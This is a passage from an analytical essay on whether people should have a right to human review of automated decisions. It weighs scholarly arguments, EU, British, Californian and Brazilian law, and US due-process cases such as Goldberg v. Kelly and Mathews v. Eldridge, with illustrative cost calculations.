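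The experiments give little support for limiting the right to cases above a minimum stake. The algorithm's disadvantage was about 0.35 points in the camera story and 0.56 in the manslaughter story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People still thought the algorithm less fair when only $2,500 was in dispute.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

A person who loses a benefit may want somebody to explain why and take responsibility. Huq thinks the demand for reasons would also count against many human decisions, because the state often acts without giving any. Police officers stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually with no explanation. He adds that automated decisions have human reasons behind them, since people chose the system's purpose, its data and the factors it considers.

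Those reasons may explain why the software adds up all the payments in a month, but not why the office thinks the woman earned money that she didn't, which is what she asks. Software could perhaps explain that too, but it can't take responsibility for the answer. A caseworker can say that the decision was hers, defend it to a manager or a court, and face consequences if she was careless. Green's warning about blame applies here, because an official who had no time or power to decide differently is only a scapegoat. The caseworker can answer for the decision only if it was a human decision in the full sense.

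The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a deeper version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be subject to judgement, so that the judge and the person before her could in principle change places. A judge who sends a man to prison lives under the same criminal law and might be tried under it, but software never will be. This argument would hold even if software made better decisions than human judges.

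At least one senior judge seems to find this argument partly persuasive. Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, worries that AI could one day reach fairer outcomes than human judges, but he also thinks its lack of conscious experience could make the law "inhuman" (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*).

In practice, the person deciding is often unlikely to change places with the person affected. A caseworker with a secure salary may never need help with her rent, and few judges ever face trial. Defenders can answer that living under the same rules is what matters, however small the chance that the rules will ever apply to the person deciding. That is a form of equality, but a weak one, and a tenant might sensibly give it up for a decision that is more likely to be right.

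The argument is more persuasive when a decision assigns blame, and here Huq partly agrees. He imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. When he is out, he can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, but a friend who looks at it has better evidence in one respect, because she would have noticed another colour. Statistics about similar people are like Huq's bet. They may be good enough to predict what someone will do, but they are a bad basis for finding that the woman lied about her wages, because they would be the same if she had told the truth. Huq doesn't think this supports a general right to a human decision, since a machine can also use evidence about the individual. But he does say that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and he thinks many of the questions courts decide have one.

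On this view, whether a case needs a human depends on the kind of question it raises. A £60 penalty for lying on a form involves an accusation of dishonesty, while a £6,000 adjustment to housing costs may be plain arithmetic. If only cases worth at least £200 went to a human, a machine would still decide the accusation. A fee is also hard to justify where the state is the accuser, since the accused would be paying for the chance to reply. A moderate wait is less harmful, but after two years the official who made the decision may have left, and nobody else may be able to explain it.

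### The last word

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, made a different argument in a series of speeches. At Durham University, Vos (2025) said that judicial decisions differ from all others because they are "the end of the road". If a ministry's software miscalculates a pension, the pensioner can go to court, but she has nobody left to turn to if a machine also decides her case there and she cannot appeal to a human.

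Vos himself saw that if a human judge remains available on appeal, many people will ask why machines shouldn't make the routine decisions first. His argument requires a human only at the end of a dispute.

It also assumes that people can get to court. The woman has a legal right to challenge the housing office there, but someone who works shifts in two shops may have neither the money nor the days off to do it. In that case, the software's refusal is the final decision about her rent. Vos treats administrative decisions as different in kind because the courts can review them, but that difference matters less when fewer people are able to go to court.

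Vos also argues that an AI is probably not an "independent and impartial tribunal" of the kind the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. He says a machine's answers depend on its training, and it can't feel sympathy or show mercy. He acknowledges that upbringing shapes human judges too, and says he can see both sides. Huq would add that nobody has a right to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right to a human. A more practical worry is that if the government commissions and adjusts the system that decides claims against it, the system's independence is doubtful, however well it reasons.

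In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) allows an exception for people who agree to have a machine decide, but only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation and a careful public debate. He has long suggested that an injured person might rather have an AI assess her damages at once than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure. Some American construction firms can already take small disputes to an AI arbitrator, and a human reviews its draft awards.

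The injured person's choice shows how a wait can undermine consent. She may choose the machine because she trusts it. But if she chooses it because she can't go two years without the money, she has hardly given up her right freely. Anyone who accepts Vos's exception should therefore also accept a limit on the wait for a human decision. Otherwise a government could leave the right unchanged in law while people waive it because the wait is too long.

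Vos expected economic pressure to erode the rule in any case. In the April speech he said that "basic economics" would bring machines into routine judicial decisions, at first by agreement and soon almost automatically. By August, in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) thought it quite likely that people would come to accept machines for small disputes at first instance. He also feared that human judges would remain in charge in name only, because a judge who receives 1,000 recommendations from a machine will inevitably come under pressure to approve them.

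Finality is the reason that comes closest to justifying an absolute right, though only to one human decision before the matter closes. Before that decision, machines, waits and conditions are all acceptable. At the last stage, a long wait is acceptable only with interim protection or something equally effective, and a fee only if people who can't afford it can still get through. A minimum stake is the hardest limit to reconcile with this right, because a machine would make the final decision in every dispute below the threshold. Vos's forecast about small disputes avoids this problem only if the losing party can still appeal to a human, and he left open whether the law should guarantee that in every case.

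### What the critics would have instead

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual standards. He leaves how it would satisfy privacy, equality and due process for later work. Coglianese describes a broader right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He expects that people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right.

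Such a right could do a lot for tenants who never complain, especially if a regulator enforced it for them. It would be much harder for the woman to use by herself. She would have to show that the system was faulty in general, which would take data, a statistician and perhaps a lawsuit, when all she needs is half an hour of a caseworker's time. She might also lose, because a system can meet every standard and still be wrong about her. Huq accepts this. He argues that a mistake in one case does not by itself show that the system has wronged anybody, and he compares it to the wrongful convictions that criminal courts tolerate, although those courts also hear appeals from people who say they were wrongly convicted.

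In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further than either. She argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, that institutions should have a duty to use it, and that the law should sometimes forbid humans to intervene. She points to aviation, where international rules let aircraft fly only a thousand feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot and their instruments are accurate enough. She wants lawmakers to compare machines with the humans who would otherwise do the job, instead of with an ideal. Her comparison covers performance, access, explainability, how easily people can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability.

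That comparison is fair, and it counts against any human process with a year's backlog. But some of her examples don't fully support her argument. In the child-welfare study she cites, algorithmic tools helped caseworkers do their jobs better, which doesn't justify removing the caseworkers. Everyone also agrees on what an aircraft's altitude should be, but people disagree about what makes a criminal sentence fair or when the state should take a child from its parents.

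Adam-Prassl thinks the right has failed on every count, but he is less hostile to human involvement than Lobel. He objects to relying only on a human "in the loop", meaning a person inserted into the automated process, and would give those affected more ways to contest the results. If contesting a result means that someone with authority reconsiders it, he is much closer to supporting human review on request than one would expect from his verdict.

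## Human review in data-protection law

Adams-Prassl would probably accept much of what European data-protection law already provides. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, bans some automated decisions and gives people a right to human review of others. It also limits how long an organisation may take to respond to a request and when it may charge a fee.

### Which decisions Article 22 covers

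Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a person rubber-stamp automated decisions, and guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators adopted in 2018 warn against inventing a human role for that purpose. When several drivers sued Uber over dismissals for alleged fraud, the company said that its staff had checked the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that these checks were little more than symbolic.

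The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. The 2018 guidelines give the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the woman's rent refusal clearly qualifies. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Most targeted advertisements fall below the threshold. Because the threshold depends on seriousness instead of a sum of money, a court can consider what losing £15 means to the person who lost it.

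Article 22(2) lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Cost can affect whether a decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. The regulators interpret the word strictly and ask whether a less intrusive method would work, but they also give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't in practice sift them without software. On that reading, a large enough workload can lift the ban. The rejected applicants still have a right to human review afterwards, because Article 22(3) lets people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision when the organisation relies on a contract or on consent.

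The woman's position is less secure. She has no contract with the housing office, and she could hardly consent freely when it controls her rent. The office therefore needs a law that authorises automated refusals, and Article 22(3) does not cover decisions made under such a law. The law must contain "suitable measures" to protect her. A recital lists human intervention among these measures, but recitals don't bind as articles do. The gap is odd because she has only one housing office, whereas someone rejected by a bank can try another.

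Under Article 23, the EU or a member state may further limit the rights in Articles 12 to 22 by law, provided that the law respects the essence of people's fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate to an important public aim. The permitted aims include budgetary matters and social security. The right is therefore not absolute, and saving public money can be a reason to limit it. But a legislature has to make that choice in public, so an office that has run out of money cannot limit the right on its own.

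### The credit-score cases

Often one organisation runs the software and another announces the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could get no explanation of the score from either company, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not owe them an explanation if it had not decided anything.

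The Court also addressed the old question of whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must claim. It treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects. By the same reasoning, the housing office could not avoid the prohibition by having a clerk forward the software's refusals.

It is less clear who should provide the human reviewer. A reviewer at SCHUFA could correct the score, but only the bank could grant the loan, and the bank's reviewer might not be able to tell what was wrong with the score. A useful review may need both reviewers, and so cost more than either organisation expects.

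In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a phone company refused a customer a mobile contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found the customer's credit too weak. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the outcome might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

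The Court linked this explanation to Article 22(3) because people cannot contest a decision effectively if they don't understand it. Explanations may also save reviewers time. If the woman knows that the software counted a late payment as extra wages, she can send the payslip that proves it, and the caseworker doesn't have to search the whole file.

### A month to respond, and no charge

Article 12 sets the terms for requests under Articles 15 to 22, including requests for human intervention and for a copy of one's data. The organisation must tell the person what it has done without undue delay and within a month. It may take up to two more months where the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must announce the extension and give its reasons within the first month. It cannot charge for acting on a request unless it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded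 or excessive", in which case it may charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs or refuse to act.

Suppose these terms govern review in the housing office, and 2,000 refused applicants ask for a caseworker to review their cases. The office may not charge them £10 each for asking, or stop after 1,000 reviews because its budget has run out. The woman should hear back within a month, or three at most.

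Three months is still a long time to go without help with rent, and the refusal stands in the meantime. If she disputes the accuracy of the income figure, Article 18 lets her require the office to restrict its use of the figure while it checks. But the office doesn't have to pay her during that time, so this is much weaker than interim protection.

The rules are unclear about when a backlog justifies the extra two months. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, argues in its 2023 guidelines on access requests that a big company cannot extend the deadline merely because it receives many requests. It accepts that a temporary surge, for example after unusual publicity, may be a good reason. A recession might therefore justify an extension for the housing office, but permanent understaffing would not.

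The deadline is also poorly worded. It applies to informing the person about "action taken", so an office might claim to have met it by writing to say that it had passed her file to a caseworker. A court should reject that claim because it would defeat the purpose of a deadline, but a clearer rule would require the new decision itself within the three months.

### When a request is excessive

The Court's main rulings on fees and misuse concern access to data and complaints to regulators, but they are directly relevant to how organisations may treat requests for human review.

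In one of these cases (C-307/22), a dental patient in Germany who suspected mistakes in the treatment asked for a copy of the records. German law let the dentist charge for it. In 2023 the Court held that a member state may not make patients pay for a first copy to protect the economic interests of those who treat them, even if, as here, the patient wants the records for a possible lawsuit.

The Court then considered a case in which someone had sent the Austrian regulator 77 complaints in about twenty months (C-416/23). The regulator had refused to deal with another one, under a rule worded much like Article 12(5). In January 2025 the Court held that the number of complaints did not by itself make them excessive, and that the regulator had to show an abusive intention. It also pointed to member states' duty to give regulators enough resources to handle the complaints they receive, which is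 close to a direct answer to an office that says it can't afford its reviewers.

However, a single data subject access request (DSAR) can be excessive. DLA Piper's *EU CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026) describes an Austrian man who signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and demanded access to his data just under two weeks later. In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an organisation may refuse a first request if it proves abusive intent. According to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, intent matters more than the number of requests, and the time between providing the data and asking for it is relevant evidence. Heuking's *ECJ* (2026) explains that the organisation must show that the person's sole aim was to create the conditions for a claim for damages.

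Someone who asks a caseworker to correct a refusal is using the right as intended, even if thousands of others are doing the same. Article 12(5) therefore protects organisations against individuals who misuse the right, but hardly at all against heavy demand. A request might be "manifestly unfounded" if the applicant admits to earning three times the income limit and alleges no mistake. But in most hopeless cases, somebody has to read the file to find that out, which is most of the work of a review.

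### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both articles in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the same decision. Employers would no longer need to show that reading applications was impractical, whether they had forty applicants or tens of thousands.

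The proposed changes to Article 12 mainly concern access to data. Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy* reports that organisations could charge for an access request, or reject it, if the person "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Under an accompanying recital, they would have to establish only to a "reasonable level" that a request was excessive or abusive. The German dental patient wanted the records for a possible lawsuit, which could count as abuse on a broad reading of this wording.

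Limits on access would make human review harder to use, even if review itself stayed free. The woman can't point to the late payment if she can't find out that the software counted it. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Omnibus would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Turki also recalls how Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights.

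EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported approvingly that national governments had dropped the change to Article 22 from their first compromise text by March 2026. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a later version contained a recital restating the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would still have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR.

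The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 21 October 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 22 October 2026). Its committees on industry and on civil liberties share responsibility for the proposal (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). National leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. As of early December, Articles 12 and 22 therefore still apply in their original form.

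### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the existing rules. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers gave them low ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the accounts permanently. The authority found that these decisions broke the ban on fully automated decision-making and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

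The authority found that no human had reviewed the drivers' cases, so whether a reviewer had been careful enough was not at issue. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this in part. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

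Even if Uber reviewed suspensions when drivers complained, the drivers had already lost access to their work. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying that 126 were deactivated in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. But the small number also weakens any argument that checking cases beforehand would cost too much. At half an hour each, 126 cases would have taken 63 hours. The argument against checking beforehand is stronger for temporary suspensions, which are probably far more common, and where a delay might let a dishonest driver go on overcharging passengers. Even then, an employee on call could check the evidence quickly. The EU's Platform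 Work Directive now separately requires a human to make decisions to suspend or terminate platform workers' accounts.

Uber's fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites an analysis in which courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. It calculates Uber's fine at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. It also says the Commission's version of Article 22 would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That version could have helped the company if deactivating drivers was necessary for their contracts, though Uber would still have had to provide human intervention on request.

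### Britain's new rules

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which permit most of the decisions that the EU's version forbids. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and still limits the rules to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For every other significant automated decision, the organisation needs no special exception but must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

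The woman loses some protection because the housing office no longer has to bring its refusals within an exception to a ban. But Article 22C covers her whether or not the office relies on a contract or consent, while the EU's Article 22(3) applies only if it relies on one of them. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, people refused through an automated decision authorised by law had one month to ask for a new decision. Article 22C sets no time limit for asking and provides for no fee, but it also sets no deadline of its own for the caseworker.

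If the regulator and the courts interpret "meaningful" loosely, the office could avoid the safeguards by adding a token human presence. The ICO's draft guidance would rule out the crudest versions of this. However, Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and which effects are significant. They could therefore narrow the right by redefining the decisions it covers, without introducing a fee.

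*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls British law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused". The committee found that no single body coordinates regulation, which leaves gaps where people suffer harm and cannot get redress. Its examples include systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses.

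The committee also heard that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. This is a serious problem because people have to request human review to get it. PPC Land reports that in the Netherlands, where the GDPR has applied for eight years, a survey by the data-protection authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. This lack of awareness keeps the cost of review down, but even defenders of limits could not justify it as a way to save money. An organisation's current workload is therefore a poor guide to what the right would cost if people knew about it.

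### California lets businesses choose the form

California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, generally require businesses to let people opt out when a machine replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Human involvement exempts a decision from the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the machine's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

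But a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the system's output and consider what the person submits. Narrower exceptions cover some hiring decisions and the allocation of work and pay, provided that the system works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Businesses will probably prefer the appeal because it requires less human review. In the invented housing office, caseworkers had 5,000 files a year under an opt-out and only 2,000 under review on request. A public housing office would not be a "business" under these rules, but a large private landlord might be. A quick appeal is a reasonable substitute for an opt-out for people who mainly want mistakes corrected, but it offers little to those who object to being judged by a machine at all.

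A separate Californian bill, SB 947, was stricter about discipline and dismissal. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his earlier bill on automated management, SB 7, in October 2025, partly because he thought its restrictions too broad. As introduced, SB 947 barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and required a human to check the system's findings independently. A later appeal could not replace that check.

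Reviewing dismissals is a sensible use of reviewers' time. A dismissal harms the worker a great deal and often rests on an accusation. Dismissals are also much rarer than the small decisions that scheduling software makes, which run to thousands a week. An employer who can't spare an hour to investigate before dismissing someone probably has a weak case for the dismissal.

### Brazil removed the human

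Brazil is the clearest example of a government that rejected the right because of its cost. Its general data-protection law, passed in 2018, originally let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. A presidential decree removed those words before the law took effect. When Congress turned the decree into ordinary legislation in 2019, it tried to restore the human reviewer, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, and the veto stood.

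In the veto message, Bolsonaro argued that human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He also said it would interfere with credit-risk assessment, reduce the supply of credit to consumers, and affect inflation and monetary policy. Because review would have happened only on request, the strength of this objection depends largely on how many people would ask for a review and what each would cost, but the message gave no estimate of either.

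The provision the president vetoed was also milder than the veto message suggests, because Congress had proposed only a qualified right. The national data-protection authority would have set the details, taking into account the nature and size of the organisation and the volume of its data processing. It could perhaps have given a start-up with six employees lighter duties than a bank.

Brazilians can still request a review, but a machine may carry it out. An automated review can correct a mistake if the company enters new information or uses a different system. If the same software processes the same data, it will usually give the same answer, so the woman with two jobs would probably be told again that she earned too much.

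A Brazilian AI bill, PL 2338/2023, could restore a right to human review. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review that takes account of the context, the risk and the state of technological development. This wording leaves more room for limits than anything in Article 12 of the GDPR. A company might use Huq's argument about accuracy as a legal defence, claiming that its system has become accurate enough to make human review unnecessary.

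### The kinds of limit these laws use

| Law or bill | What narrows the right | When a human acts | Charge to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated, significant decisions; three exceptions to the ban | Before the decision, or on request where a contract or consent applies | None, unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Britain, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, significant decisions | Usually on request afterwards | None provided for in Article 22C |
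| California, privacy rules | Listed types of decision by covered businesses | After an opt-out, or on appeal if the business prefers | None provided for |
| California, SB 947 as introduced | Discipline and dismissal | Before the employer acts | None |
| Brazil, current law | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | Never required | Not applicable |

Most of these laws save money by requiring a human for fewer kinds of decision, and do not charge people whose cases qualify. None lets an organisation stop reviewing cases once it has spent a fixed sum. Only the GDPR expressly allows a fee, and only for requests that the organisation can show are obviously baseless or abusive.

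Unlike charging, limiting scope treats rich and poor applicants alike. It also puts the choice in legislation, where voters can see it. But it gives organisations a strong reason to argue about definitions. A company that would have to pay for 2,000 reviews can avoid them all by persuading a court that its staff were meaningfully involved, or that the decisions were not significant.

Free review can still be slow or superficial. None of these laws sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, and Article 12 allows up to three months for a response without protecting the person's income in the meantime. A housing office could therefore save money by delaying its responses and rushing its reviews while still complying with the wording of the GDPR.

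## Human decision-makers and hearings in administrative law

Public offices carried out slow and superficial reviews long before software made decisions. Administrative law, which governs how public authorities treat people, has therefore had to settle who must hear a case, when, and at what cost to the state. American judges have been unusually open about the cost. The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and property here includes benefits that a statute entitles someone to.

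### A hearing before the money stops

In 1968, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare had to discuss it with them before recommending that the payments stop. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient received a letter and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could send a written statement but could not speak to the official. If the official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. Only then could the recipient have a full hearing before an independent officer.

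In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that review by three people was not enough to justify stopping someone's welfare payments. Recipients first had to be able to present their case in person to the official who decided it, and to question witnesses against them. That official had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons. The Court thought most recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and that nobody could adapt a written statement to the points the official turned out to think important.

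New York argued that stopping payments immediately saved money and that most people accepted the decision. The Court agreed that earlier hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. But it said that a welfare recipient might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It suggested that the city could reduce the expense by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well.

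Although the Court rejected the cost argument, it required only a basic hearing because some welfare departments had very heavy caseloads. It did not require a complete record, a long written decision or a lawyer at public expense.

*Goldberg* is the classic case of interim protection, which also changes who suffers from a delay. New York's rules already required a full hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but the state admitted that it did not meet these limits. When the hearing came after benefits were cut off, a delay cost the state nothing and left the recipient without money. Once the state had to continue payments until the hearing, delays cost it money.

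Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating. He also predicted that officials would respond by investigating applicants for longer before paying them anything. If he was right, *Goldberg* protected people already on welfare but made applicants like the woman with two jobs wait longer. The Supreme Court has never decided whether first-time applicants have a right to due process, although several federal appeals courts have held that they do.

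### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He wrote back to dispute part of this, saying he had arthritis of the spine. The agency stopped his benefits, and he could have a hearing only afterwards.

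By six votes to two, the Supreme Court held that this was constitutional. Its opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), directs judges to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any extra safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

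The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits did not depend on being poor. It expected fewer mistakes, because these decisions usually depended on doctors' reports, which are easier to judge on paper than a person's honesty. Eldridge could also see his file and answer the agency's reasons before it decided. On cost, the Court expected most people to ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until it was held. It warned that money spent protecting the undeserving might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

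The first of these judgements looks weak. The Court acknowledged that people waited more than a year after their benefits ended for a decision following a hearing (Medicare appeals later took even longer). Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted. The higher figure covered only decisions that people had appealed after a first reconsideration. Some reversals also resulted from new medical evidence and did not show that the agency had misjudged the evidence it already had. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not decisive.

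In *Mathews*, the Court allowed the government to postpone a hearing because of its cost, but repeated that the government must offer some kind of hearing before someone finally loses property, and that expense alone can't settle what due process requires.

### The test with numbers

Invented figures can show how the Court's test works, though the Court itself put none on its factors. Suppose the housing office's software refuses 20,000 applicants a year. A tribunal corrects the wrongful refusals and awards back payments, but this takes many months, so the office is considering a prompt check by a caseworker. At stake for tenants is the harm of going without the money in the meantime, including debts, late fees and sometimes the loss of a flat. Say this harm averages £1,500 per wrongly refused tenant.

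Suppose 2,000 people ask for a check and 18,000 don't, and the software was wrong about one in ten of those who ask and about one in thirty of those who don't. As in the earlier example, a caseworker who spends half an hour on a file corrects 80% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. A two-hour hearing corrects 90% of the wrong refusals and also overturns 5% of the right ones. Staff time costs £40 an hour, and each mistaken approval costs £1,000 before somebody notices it.

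| Extra safeguard | Wrong refusals corrected | Harm avoided | Staff cost | Cost of mistaken approvals | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the file on request | 160 | £240,000 | £40,000 | £90,000 | +£110,000 |
| Hearing on request | 180 | £270,000 | £160,000 | £90,000 | +£20,000 |
| Check of every refused file | 640 | £960,000 | £400,000 | £960,000 | −£400,000 |

A check on request is clearly worth having. Hearings are also better than nothing, but they correct only 20 more refusals than reading the file does, for an extra £120,000, or £6,000 per additional correction. That would be worthwhile only if those 20 tenants stood to suffer far more than average, for instance by losing their homes.

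The result for checking every file depends almost entirely on how one counts mistaken approvals. Under *Mathews*, money paid to ineligible people counts as a cost. If the office counted wrongful refusals but not mistaken approvals, checking every file would produce a surplus of £560,000 instead of a deficit of £400,000, and would be the best of the three options.

Interim protection makes delay more expensive for the office, because it must keep paying tenants until a caseworker has checked their cases. Suppose the software decides to stop payments of £100 a week, and 2,000 tenants ask for a check, of whom 1,800 don't qualify. Paying those 1,800 while they wait costs the office £180,000 a week. A six-week wait costs more than £1 million, while the caseworkers' time for all 2,000 checks costs £40,000, so the office has a strong reason to hire more caseworkers.

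Real offices seldom know these numbers. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that tested error rates should be much more central to due process, and that fairness need not reduce efficiency, because errors also make officials' work harder. An office can only guess at the second factor unless it runs a test, for example by having caseworkers decide a random sample of files without seeing the software's answers and then investigating the disagreements.

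In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron identified another problem with the *Mathews* test. Finding out how a computer system makes decisions has a high fixed cost, which the test can't easily compare with the benefit of correcting many separate decisions. If it takes £50,000 of expert time to discover that the software counts late payments as extra wages, no single tenant's case could justify the expense, even if the fault does £750,000 of harm across 500 tenants.

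Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that individual challenges can help find such faults. The table leaves out this benefit, which the office gets only if the caseworker reports the cause of a mistake and somebody acts on the report.

### When the decider must meet the person

The Supreme Court returned to face-to-face hearings in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979). The government had paid some pensioners and disabled workers too much and was recovering the money from their later benefits. They could object that it had miscalculated or ask it to waive the debt. People who were not at fault qualified for a waiver if recovery would deprive them of necessary income or be "against equity and good conscience".

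The U.S. Supreme Court held that officials could decide claims of miscalculation on paper, even though a few would involve someone's honesty. But a person seeking a waiver had to be able to speak to the decision-maker before recovery began. Whether the person was at fault depended on things like good faith, intelligence and health, and the Court did not see how an official could assess these without personal contact. It doubted that written statements were enough to tell "a genuine hard luck story from a fabricated tall tale."

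The woman's dispute about a late payment is a matter of calculation, so under this approach a caseworker could settle it from her payslips. If the office accused her of hiding wages, she would have a much stronger case for a meeting.

The hearings in the case appear to have saved people little money. After lower courts ordered them, the government held about 2,000 short conferences between January 1977 and October 1978, and 30 (1.5%) changed the outcome. The average overpayment was a little over $500, so if these debts were typical, people saved an average of about $7.50 per conference. The Court nevertheless thought the reversals confirmed that paper reviews missed some good cases.

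The Court could do so partly because it based the waiver ruling on the Social Security Act instead of the Constitution. Congress had written that there "shall be no" recovery from people who qualified for a waiver, and the Court read this as requiring accuracy. A legislature can therefore give people more process than the *Mathews* test would. Waiver requests were also uncommon. In 1977, only 3.4% of the pensioners and survivors whose overpayments the government could recover asked for a waiver.

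### Is accuracy all that matters?

The law professor Jerry Mashaw made the classic objection to *Mathews* in 1976, soon after the judgment. He argued that the Court had turned due process into a utilitarian calculation that neglected people's dignity and equality. In *Goldberg*, the Court had at least mentioned the nation's commitment to the "dignity and well-being" of everyone within its borders, whereas the second factor of the *Mathews* test measures a hearing's value by the mistakes it prevents.

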